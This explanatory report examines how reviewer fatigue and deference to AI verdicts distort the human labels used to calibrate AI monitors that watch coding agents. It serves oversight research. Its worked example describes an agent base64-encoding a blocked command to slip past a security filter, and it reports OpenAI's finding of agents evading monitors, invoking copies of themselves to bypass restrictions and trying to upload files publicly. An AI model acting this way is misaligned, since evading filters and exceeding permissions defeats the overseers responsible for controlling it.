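# How reviewer fatigue and deference to AI verdicts corrupt the labels used to calibrate AI monitors

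## How human labels are used to calibrate an AI monitor

An AI monitor is a model that reads the outputs or actions of another AI system and flags suspected violations of a rule. Companies run monitors because agents and chat assistants produce far more text than people could read. (When the model scores answers in an evaluation instead of watching live work, researchers usually call it a judge.) Monitors make mistakes in both directions, and the people who run one find out how often by comparing it with human labels, meaning a person's judgment, case by case, of whether a violation took place. The same labels help them decide how suspicious a case has to look before the monitor raises a flag. Calibration here covers both jobs, the scoring and the tuning. (Statisticians often mean something narrower: whether cases scored at 70 percent turn out to be violations 70 percent of the time.)

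Calibration works only if the human labels are more accurate than the monitor, or at least wrong on different cases. Reviewers who have already seen the monitor's decision may defer to it. Reviewers who have gone through several hundred near-identical cases may stop noticing unusual ones. In either case, the team grades the monitor against labels that partly reflect the monitor's own decisions or the reviewers' fatigue.

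### One case, from transcript to label

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus surrounding software that lets it plan, act and observe the result in a loop. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a failing build, and a security filter blocks one of the agent's commands. The agent rewrites the command in base64, an encoding that turns text into an opaque string of characters, and the command gets past the filter.

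The monitor receives the transcript, which contains the engineer's request, the agent's written reasoning, and every command and result. It returns a risk score, say 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, and software compares the score with a threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies a guard that screens an agent's actions before they run. In its simplest form, the guard's rule is to allow action *a* if its score *s(a)* is below the threshold θ and otherwise escalate it to a person. With a score of 72 and θ at 60, the monitor flags the base64 case. That outcome, flagged or cleared, is the monitor's verdict.

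Next a reviewer opens the case, decodes the command, sees that the agent deliberately bypassed the filter, and records a violation. The team adds the score and label (72, violation) to the calibration set, the human-labeled cases it uses to set the threshold and estimate the monitor's error rates.

Weeks later, the team replays the whole set at every possible threshold. At a threshold of 60, the base64 case counts as a catch, and at 80 as a miss. If the reviewer had called it harmless, it would count as a false alarm at 60 and a correct clearance at 80. So changing that label turns the case from a reason to lower the threshold into a reason to raise it.

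### Counting the errors

Suppose the calibration set holds 1,000 cases and, for now, that every label is correct. The counts below are invented round numbers.

| Monitor's verdict at θ = 60 | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Cleared | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the monitor flags, which here is 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears, which is 855 of 900, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are true violations, which is 80 of 125, or 64 percent.

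Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, and a calibration set usually contains a much higher share of them than live traffic does. If the same monitor is run on 100,000 transcripts of which only 100 contain a violation, it still catches 80 of the violations, but it also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 harmless transcripts, or 4,995. Precision drops to about 1.6 percent, and reviewers open about 63 flagged transcripts for each real violation they find.

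To choose a threshold, a team also has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for stopping a safe one. With a simplified penalty of 50 for any miss and 1 for any false alarm, the total for the table above is 20 × 50 + 45 = 1,045. A lower threshold that caught 90 of the 100 violations but raised 225 false alarms would total 10 × 50 + 225 = 725, so it would be the better choice even though precision would fall to 29 percent. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the higher threshold is better (245 against 325), and the two are equal at 18 to 1. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio is a chosen value and that a milder one would shift the best threshold. The penalties are a policy decision, but every other number in the calculation comes from the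 labels.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system of this kind, which monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from bespoke or local setups. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its calls to outside tools and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The behaviors it found included agents encoding commands in base64 to get around monitors, calling other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

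OpenAI sent only the higher-severity cases in this traffic to human reviewers, within 30 minutes, and models alone reviewed the rest. The company also ran several monitors, including older models, over each transcript, which gives some protection against one model's blind spots.

One piece of evidence that OpenAI's monitor missed little was that it flagged everything employees reported on their own, and more. But this is a weak estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, because employees report what they see and think looks wrong, and a violation that both they and the monitor overlook is never counted.

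The system has since grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A person who receives a case therefore knows that an earlier layer found it suspicious. OpenAI evaluates the system with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. Simulated attacks are already labeled, because whoever wrote them knows they are attacks, but a person or another model has to label the live traffic.

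These judgments now affect estimates of how models behave, as well as whether an alarm goes off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes internal deployment monitoring among the ways the company measures its models' behavior, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. If the company's figure for the monitor's sensitivity is wrong, its estimate of how often its models misbehave will be wrong too.

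### Where the labels come from

The cleanest labels come from a blind sample. The team draws cases from the traffic, hides the monitor's verdicts and asks people to judge each case from the transcript alone. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how reasoning in language models relates to biased answers, provides a rough example for a judge. Two annotators independently labeled 100 reasoning traces, and the researchers scored the judge against those labels.

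Blind samples tend to be small because labeling them takes up people's time. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on labeling in education research, describes a test that compares a model with at least three annotators on 50 to 100 examples. That may be plenty for a question where both answers are common, but it can be nearly useless for a monitor. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 100 will contain none about nine times out of ten. Teams can oversample the cases most likely to matter, as *BiasTrace* did by favoring traces that ended in wrong answers. They then have to correct for the oversampling before they make any claims about precision in live use.

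Collecting labels from the flagged queue takes far less extra work, because reviewers already confirm or correct the monitor's verdict on each case it escalates, and the team can keep those decisions as labels. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labeling system built around language models, notes a wider shift toward people validating or correcting a model's labels instead of writing their own.

The queue contains only the 125 flagged cases in the top row of the table. Reviewers never see the 20 missed violations, so a team can use the queue to estimate precision but not sensitivity. Its labels are also assisted labels, given by people who have seen the monitor's verdict and sometimes its argument. OpenAI, for instance, describes AI reviewers that diagnose failures across millions of conversations and support each diagnosis with an explanation and quoted evidence. Anyone who reads such a diagnosis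 before the transcript already has an answer in mind. The effect on measured accuracy can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

Everyday approvals and denials could serve as a third source of labels. Reid and colleagues note that the software around an agent may include approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. Each decision leaves a record, and a team short of labels could treat approved actions as harmless and denied ones as violations. These records accumulate quickly and take no extra work to collect.

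Approval logs also record whether a person let an action go ahead at that moment, which is not the same as whether it breaks a rule. An engineer may deny a harmless command because the task has changed, or approve a risky one because the risk is worth taking that day. Turan sorts actions into safe, needs approval, and blocked. If the guard rightly stops an action that needs approval and the user rightly approves it, a log that treats approval as "harmless" would record the guard's correct decision as a false alarm. Turan instead scores the guard against a separate set of 125 actions that one person labeled by hand. Approval logs have the same weaknesses as the queue, because people see only the actions that the guard stopped and know that it stopped them.

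### Corrupted labels and ordinary disagreement

In this report, a label is corrupted if it differs from the one the same reviewer would have given under the same rule when rested and without seeing the AI's verdict. Psychologists have named several ways this can happen, and people often conflate them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Suppose the monitor had cleared the base64 case. The reviewer sees "cleared", thinks a close check is unnecessary, and skims the transcript without decoding the command that contains the evidence. *Modernizing Ground Truth* warns that annotators may show this bias by accepting a model's suggestions uncritically.

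Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgment. It can affect even a reviewer who examines the case fully. For example, a reviewer who would have rated a command's severity at 45 might decode it, think about it and still rate it 65 because the monitor's score of 72 was on the screen. A colleague's guess could have the same effect. Anchoring changes a yes-or-no label only when it moves a borderline case across the threshold, and the result then looks just like automation bias. For most calibration purposes, the deference rate *d* can represent both effects. It is the share of cases in which the reviewer adopts the monitor's verdict in place of their own judgment.

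People detect fewer infrequent signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decrement. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers protects labels from deference but not from this effect. A reviewer with a blind sample who reads the base64 transcript late in a long session, after hours of harmless builds, can miss a command that they would have caught in the first twenty minutes.

Ordinary disagreement is something else. Two rested people, neither of whom has seen a verdict, may still differ over the base64 case because the rule is vague. Does it count as circumvention if the filter blocked the command by mistake? Both answers are honest, and neither reviewer would change theirs after a night's sleep. Tolerance for risk can divide people in the same way. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments, and the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions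 safe where the cautious one called 45 safe. (Simulated reviewers are poor evidence of how much real ones would differ, but the kind of split is familiar.)

Disagreement between annotators limits how precisely anyone can score a monitor, and clearer instructions can reduce it. In *BiasTrace*, annotators marked whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a bias. Their agreement on this label started at a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 1.00 after the researchers refined the instructions, descriptions and examples.

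A high kappa means much less when the labels are assisted. Two reviewers who both copy the monitor's verdict will always agree, even when the monitor is wrong.

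## What happens to labels when reviewers see the verdict first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* provides the clearest measurement of how far a model's suggestions move human labels. For this experiment, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT hired 410 annotators on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Unmet community needs". Many of these choices are judgment calls, so the task is closer to deciding whether an agent meant to get around a filter than to checking whether it ran a particular command.

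Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the text. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's suggested labels. The first saw them after the words "Suggested tags:", the second after "Suggested tags from AI:", and the third already highlighted in the interface. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then with GPT-4 on another 200 excerpts, from conversations in Boston.

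### How far the labels moved

Majorities chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels in the control group, which never saw them, and 81 to 87 percent in the groups that did, depending on the display. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 rose by a larger factor, from 8 percent among the five control annotators to between 28 and 38 percent in the assisted groups, and was highest in the group with highlighted suggestions. Adding the words "from AI" made little difference. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with majorities choosing 65 percent of them.

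These numbers give a rough estimate of how often people deferred. If the suggestions never led anyone to reject a label they would have accepted on their own, the assisted majorities accepted about 70 to 80 percent of the suggested labels that they would otherwise have rejected. This rate is for majorities of five, and the rate *d* for a single reviewer could be quite different. The majority rate is still high for a procedure that many teams would consider careful. A vote among five people protects a dataset against one careless annotator, but it offers much less protection when all five have read the same suggestion.

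GPT-4's F1 score rose along with the agreement. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of true cases. For the monitor in the earlier 1,000-case example, that is 160/225, or 0.71. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model had changed its answers.

The label "Basing decisions on data" covers speakers who mention research or evidence as a factor in their decision about vaccination. The control majority applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, and the assisted majority applied it to 19. The published scores imply that GPT-4 had suggested it for 18.

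| "Basing decisions on data" | Control labels as truth | Assisted labels as truth |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts with the label | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's correct suggestions | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-4's apparent false alarms | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4's apparent misses | 0 | 4 |
| F1 | 8/22 = 0.36 | 30/37 = 0.81 |

GPT-4 made the same 18 suggestions in both columns. At least 11 of them changed from false alarms to correct answers because a different group of people had read the suggestions and agreed with them. The label also became nearly five times as common. If the label had been "circumvented a control", the team would have concluded that its monitor was good and that its agents misbehaved nearly five times as often as the unassisted reviewers thought.

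The effect varied a lot between labels. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 with either set of labels, so its suggestions had little disagreement to remove. On "Health Education & Support", its score rose from 0.20 with the control annotators' labels to 0.76 with the assisted annotators' labels. Schroeder and colleagues think GPT-4 may have applied a different definition of that label than the control annotators did. If so, the assisted annotators adopted its definition along with its answers.

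Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each New York excerpt, against 54 seconds in the control group, though part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions. They also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. The researchers checked basic understanding with test questions that had near-unanimous answers. Annotators failed 11.6 percent of these overall, with no significant difference between groups. A team that gives more weight to labels from confident reviewers would therefore favor the assisted labels without evidence that those reviewers understood the task better.

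A much smaller test points the other way on both agreement and speed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, then labeled without the model's answers. Without them, agreement fell only slightly from its earlier 70 to 80 percent, and the work took about 50 percent longer. Two people are too few to show much about the size of the effect, and they had already seen how the model used the labels before they worked without it. Because checking was faster, the researchers had the annotators check the model's labels on the remaining 160 texts.

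### Which errors people catch

The MIT experiment could show that labels moved toward GPT-4's, but not whether they became more accurate, because conversations about vaccination have no established correct labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task for which experts had already established the right answers. In it, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the statement was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements by hand instead of using an AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong and how.

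Each participant checked ten tables. The first three statements were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

People caught 82 percent of misspelled values, such as a number with two digits confused. They caught about 77 percent of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31 percent of values that didn't meet one of the definitions, for example because they didn't cover the whole company, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

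A person can catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the statement with the table. That comparison doesn't reveal an error of definition, because the number is in the table under a plausible heading. Something similar probably happens with monitors. A reviewer would likely notice if the monitor quoted a command that the agent never ran. But if the monitor quotes the right command and misapplies the rule on circumvention, the reviewer can check the quotation, find it accurate and accept the verdict.

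Some of these failures may have nothing to do with deference. One table, from BlackBerry, came with a correct value, but people had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see that it was correct. Only 21 percent judged it correctly, so most people rejected a right answer from the "AI", the opposite of deference. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the definition errors people would have made on their own.

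### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the other half could reject it with one click. Disagreeing therefore took the first group more work than agreeing. They accepted more wrong values than the second group, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the second group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

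The two effects canceled out, so accuracy did not fall. Each wrong value that a participant left unchanged lowered their accuracy by one case in seven, and each right value left unchanged raised it by the same amount. Four of the values were wrong and three were right, so the possible loss and gain were about equal.

Because most of a monitor's verdicts are right, greater deference can make labels more accurate overall while hiding more of the monitor's errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, 935 verdicts are right and 65 are wrong. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a review tool requires a written reason for overruling the monitor, and that reviewers become 2 percentage points less likely to reject a right verdict and 20 points less likely to reject a wrong one. They would label about 19 more cases correctly and 13 more incorrectly. A team that tracked only overall accuracy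 would think the new rule had helped, even though the labels would miss 13 more of the monitor's 65 errors.

Two other changes made no clear difference. The researchers offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. It had no meaningful effect. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already trying and simply found the task difficult. The first three statements did not matter either. People who had just seen three wrong values in a row were no better at catching later errors than people who had seen three right ones. (Three errors can only put someone on guard if they notice them, of course.)

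A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more skeptical of AI did the task more accurately. They accepted fewer wrong values but rejected more right ones, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for sex, age, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the difference may partly reflect something else, such as a habit of double-checking. Still, they suggest that AI researchers may miss more errors when they evaluate AI, because they probably like it more than most people do. The staff who review an AI company's monitors could easily have the same problem.

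Time on task was a poor way to spot people who were not really checking. Participants averaged 55 seconds both on cases they got right and on cases they got wrong.

### Professionals

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to sway, and a company would hope trained reviewers would be harder to sway. Most of the evidence on trained people comes from medicine.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

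| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost the same (middle column). A team that checked its reviewers only on cases where the monitor was right could therefore not tell the best from the worst.

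These percentages are not estimates of what happens in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start were there to establish its credibility. Every reading was also assisted, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of a right suggestion with the harm of a wrong one, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

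In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

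The most experienced readers resisted false AI findings completely in the aneurysm study but often accepted wrong suggestions in the mammogram study. The small number of readers at each experience level in the aneurysm study could explain this. Another possible explanation is that a mark on a scan points to a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS rating summarizes the whole image and is harder to check. If the second explanation is right, experienced reviewers should find it easier to overrule a monitor verdict that cites a specific command than a bare risk score of 72. No published experiment has tested this on monitors.

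Training people about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

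These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If all of the harm fell on the other three, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or nearly 30 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Like the mammogram study, this one compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked alone.

A follow-up trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The red lights may have prompted the doctors to think harder, or the doctors may have deferred to the traffic light. The difference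 matters much more for calibration than for patients, because a label that depends on three other models will contain the errors those models share.

### Learning from the model or copying it

A reasonable objection is that GPT-4's suggestions improved the labels rather than corrupting them. GPT-4 may have been right about the 14 excerpts that the control group passed over. Looking for 20 different labels in every excerpt is tedious, so people overlook things, and a suggestion may draw their attention to something that is really there. If the assisted labels are better, an F1 of 0.79 is closer to the truth than 0.47.

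Models sometimes catch what people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes from text in several languages, annotators judged each item before seeing the model's output. An expert later reviewed the disagreements and sided with the model in several cases. In one, the annotators had not marked the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as coming from a vegetarian. They were working through batches of more than 10,000 items, so such an oversight is understandable.

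The MIT data also offer slight evidence that some annotators learned from GPT-4. The assisted majority applied "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts for which GPT-4 had not suggested it, which the control majority never did. Copying alone can't explain those four labels, so some annotators may have picked up a broader idea of what the label meant and applied it on their own. But the comparison rests on only four excerpts and two different groups of people, so chance could account for the difference. Learning GPT-4's definition is also an improvement only if the label's creators intended that definition. The creators were community workers in New York who had written the labels for their own purposes, and nobody asked them to settle the disputed excerpts.

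Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, either. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above the 0.47 and 0.44 that the two models scored against the control group. Both models may have noticed things that people overlooked, but they could equally have made the same mistakes, since they learned from similar text.

An experiment that separates learning from copying needs right answers that depend on neither the model nor the assisted reviewers. It also needs enough cases where the model is wrong, and judgments made without the model to show what people would have said anyway. If people are learning, they should follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong, by a wider margin than their own knowledge would explain. People who are copying will move toward the model's answer by about the same amount whether it is right or wrong.

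| Study | Independent right answers | Judgments without AI | Results split by whether the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | No | Yes, from a separate group | No |
| Beck and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Yes | Yes, from the same readers | Yes |

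The MIT experiment therefore cannot answer the objection. The emissions and mammogram experiments show that people accept wrong answers, but not how many of those answers they would have reached alone. The aneurysm study meets all three conditions, and its inexperienced readers seem to have copied the false marks. The study is small, but two larger experiments from 2026 also meet the conditions.

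In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate.

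Participants moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, and because each had given an estimate beforehand, prior knowledge does not easily explain the difference. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they still became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after trying to verify it for 20 minutes. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as support. One participant, who admitted not understanding the legal question well, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

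After their research, participants got about 74 percent of the questions right, no better than the 75 percent they would have got by copying every answer from GPT-4.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential experiment from 2022, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. That result had looked like evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it. On the factual questions, however, participants did best when they had not talked to the model at all, and each additional turn of conversation went with lower odds of a right answer. The researchers suspect a simple strategy: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise go with the model. (Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern is suggestive at best.)

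This strategy makes sense for people who only want right answers, but it means they check the model only on questions they could have answered without it. As models improve, the share of such questions shrinks and deference grows. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a reviewer today would have more reason to defer to a current model and fewer chances to see it fail.

The other experiment gives more support to the idea that people learn. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning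 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains were 5.0 points with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points with the list, both of which could have been due to chance.

Higher accuracy alone does not prove learning, because a radiologist can gain by copying a model that is right 80 percent of the time. The cases where GPT-4 was wrong are more informative. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about 30 percent of the time when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent of the time when they saw only its diagnosis. When they saw a list of five diagnoses, they matched its wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time. This is surprising, because the list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Some of the matches must be mistakes the radiologists would have made without AI, so these figures do not measure deference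 alone.

The two experiments suggest that people do both, and that how much they do of each depends on whether they can evaluate what the model gives them. Specialists with 13 or 14 years of practice could follow GPT-4's reasoning about a scan and often saw where it went wrong, while freelancers researching surgery for 20 minutes mostly could not. For AI monitors, this implies that an experienced engineer reviewing a short transcript would defer less than a contractor reviewing a long one in an unfamiliar codebase. The trial always presented the reasoning with a diagnosis, so it does not show whether the radiologists would have done as well with the evidence alone.

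*Modernizing Ground Truth* cites further work in which a model's suggested labels lowered annotators' accuracy when the suggestions were wrong. None of these studies then removed the suggestions and scored the same people on new cases with known answers, which would be the most direct test of whether they had learned anything lasting.

Even if reviewers do learn from the monitor, their labels may be useless for grading it. If a monitor is right in 935 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who copies all its verdicts will also be right in 935. Measured against those labels, the monitor gets a perfect score and none of its 65 errors show up. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen the verdicts, might be right in only 900 cases. Some of that reviewer's mistakes will make the monitor look worse than it is, but the labels can also expose violations that it missed.

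Seeing the verdict first can also change the kind of mistake reviewers make. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on grammatical labeling in which people who worked from scratch made fairly random errors, while people who corrected a program's output made more systematic ones. Adding annotators can average out random errors, but if they all see the same wrong verdict, the extra labels will mostly repeat it.

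## What fatigue, repetition and rare targets do to review

Reviewers who never see the monitor's verdict can still miss violations. They may have worked too long without a break, judged too many cases, got used to approving, or seen so few violations that they no longer expect one. People often call all of this fatigue, and in practice the causes occur together. A reviewer on their three-hundredth transcript has worked for hours, marked almost everything harmless, and learned that violations are rare.

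The causes are worth separating because they call for different remedies. A break, for example, does nothing to make violations more common.

| Possible cause | What it depends on | A comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Hours since the last break | The same 100 cases spread over one hour or three |
| Cases reviewed | Judgments made so far | 50 or 150 cases in the same three hours |
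| Habituation to approving | The run of identical answers | The same session with or without harmless cases that need some other answer |
| Rarity of violations | The share of cases that are violations | Fresh reviewers, with violations in 1 percent or 50 percent of cases |

Even these comparisons are imperfect, because no experiment can change the number of cases while holding both time and pace constant. Tripling the cases reviewed in three hours, for example, also triples the pace.

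### Time on watch

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. In his experiments, published in 1948, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

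Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines over time. According to overload theories, watching for a faint signal is hard work and drains a limited mental resource. Harder tasks do often produce a steeper decline, which is consistent with this. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that attention drifts to other thoughts. In support of this view, people report more mind wandering as a task goes on and do better when it is more varied. In a newer account, resource control, the resource stays constant but people lose the ability to keep it on the task. In the opportunity-cost model, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing.

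These theories lead to different advice for people reading transcripts. Shorter and simpler cases should help if the problem is overload, but could make things worse if it is boredom.

It also matters what kind of decline it is. Reviewers may catch fewer violations because they have become worse at telling violations from harmless cases, or because they now want stronger evidence before they call something a violation. Signal detection theory separates the two by using both the hit rate *H*, the share of violations caught, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless cases wrongly marked as violations:

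d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The value d′ measures how well a person discriminates between the two kinds of case, and *c*, the criterion, rises as they demand more evidence. (Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", which in this report means the hit rate.)

Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless cases, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a *c* of 0.40. Two hours later, the reviewer catches only 60 percent of violations. If false alarms have fallen to 1.3 percent, d′ is still 2.49 but *c* has risen to 0.99, so the reviewer can tell violations from harmless cases as well as before but needs stronger evidence to flag one. If false alarms are still at 5 percent, d′ has dropped to 1.90, so the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart.

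Hemmerich and colleagues cite researchers who argue that much of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, reflects a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. In some recent studies, stricter criteria and momentary lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, but a reduced ability to tell targets from non-targets did not. Hemmerich and colleagues also warn that the usual curve of this decline describes group averages and seldom fits individuals well.

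### Does it happen at work?

Observers in Mackworth's clock test could miss the brief double jump of the hand if they looked away. Reviewing transcripts is more like reading mammograms, because a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used records of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England and chose their own pace and breaks.

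The experts' ability to find cancers did not decline over as many as 200 cases in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The order of the cases probably doesn't explain this pattern, because for about half of the women, two experts had read the same session in opposite orders, and both showed it. The researchers used the number of cases since the last break as a proxy for time on task, so their data can't separate the effects of the two.

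Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became stricter as they went on. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found a similar pattern. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19 percent, but the radiologists also found 5 percent fewer cancers.

A change like this would affect a calibration set even if reviewers caught every obvious violation. A reviewer could label a borderline transcript a violation if it were the fifth case of the morning but harmless if it were the 150th.

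Workplace evidence was scarce before the English study. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but found only four from real workplaces. Detection dropped among wartime radar operators but not among 16 operators in a later study. At an airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as screeners limited to 20 minutes, although some decline appeared when bags arrived quickly. People who label a stored sample can usually set their own pace, as the radiologists did, but people who clear live alarms while agents wait may be more like the screeners when bags arrived quickly.

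### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue, which people often confuse with the vigilance decrement, is the claim that making many decisions tires people and that tired people fall back on easy or habitual answers. In the base64 case, a reviewer whose vigilance has lapsed misses the encoded command, while one with decision fatigue notices it but gives their usual answer without working out whether the agent meant to get around the filter.

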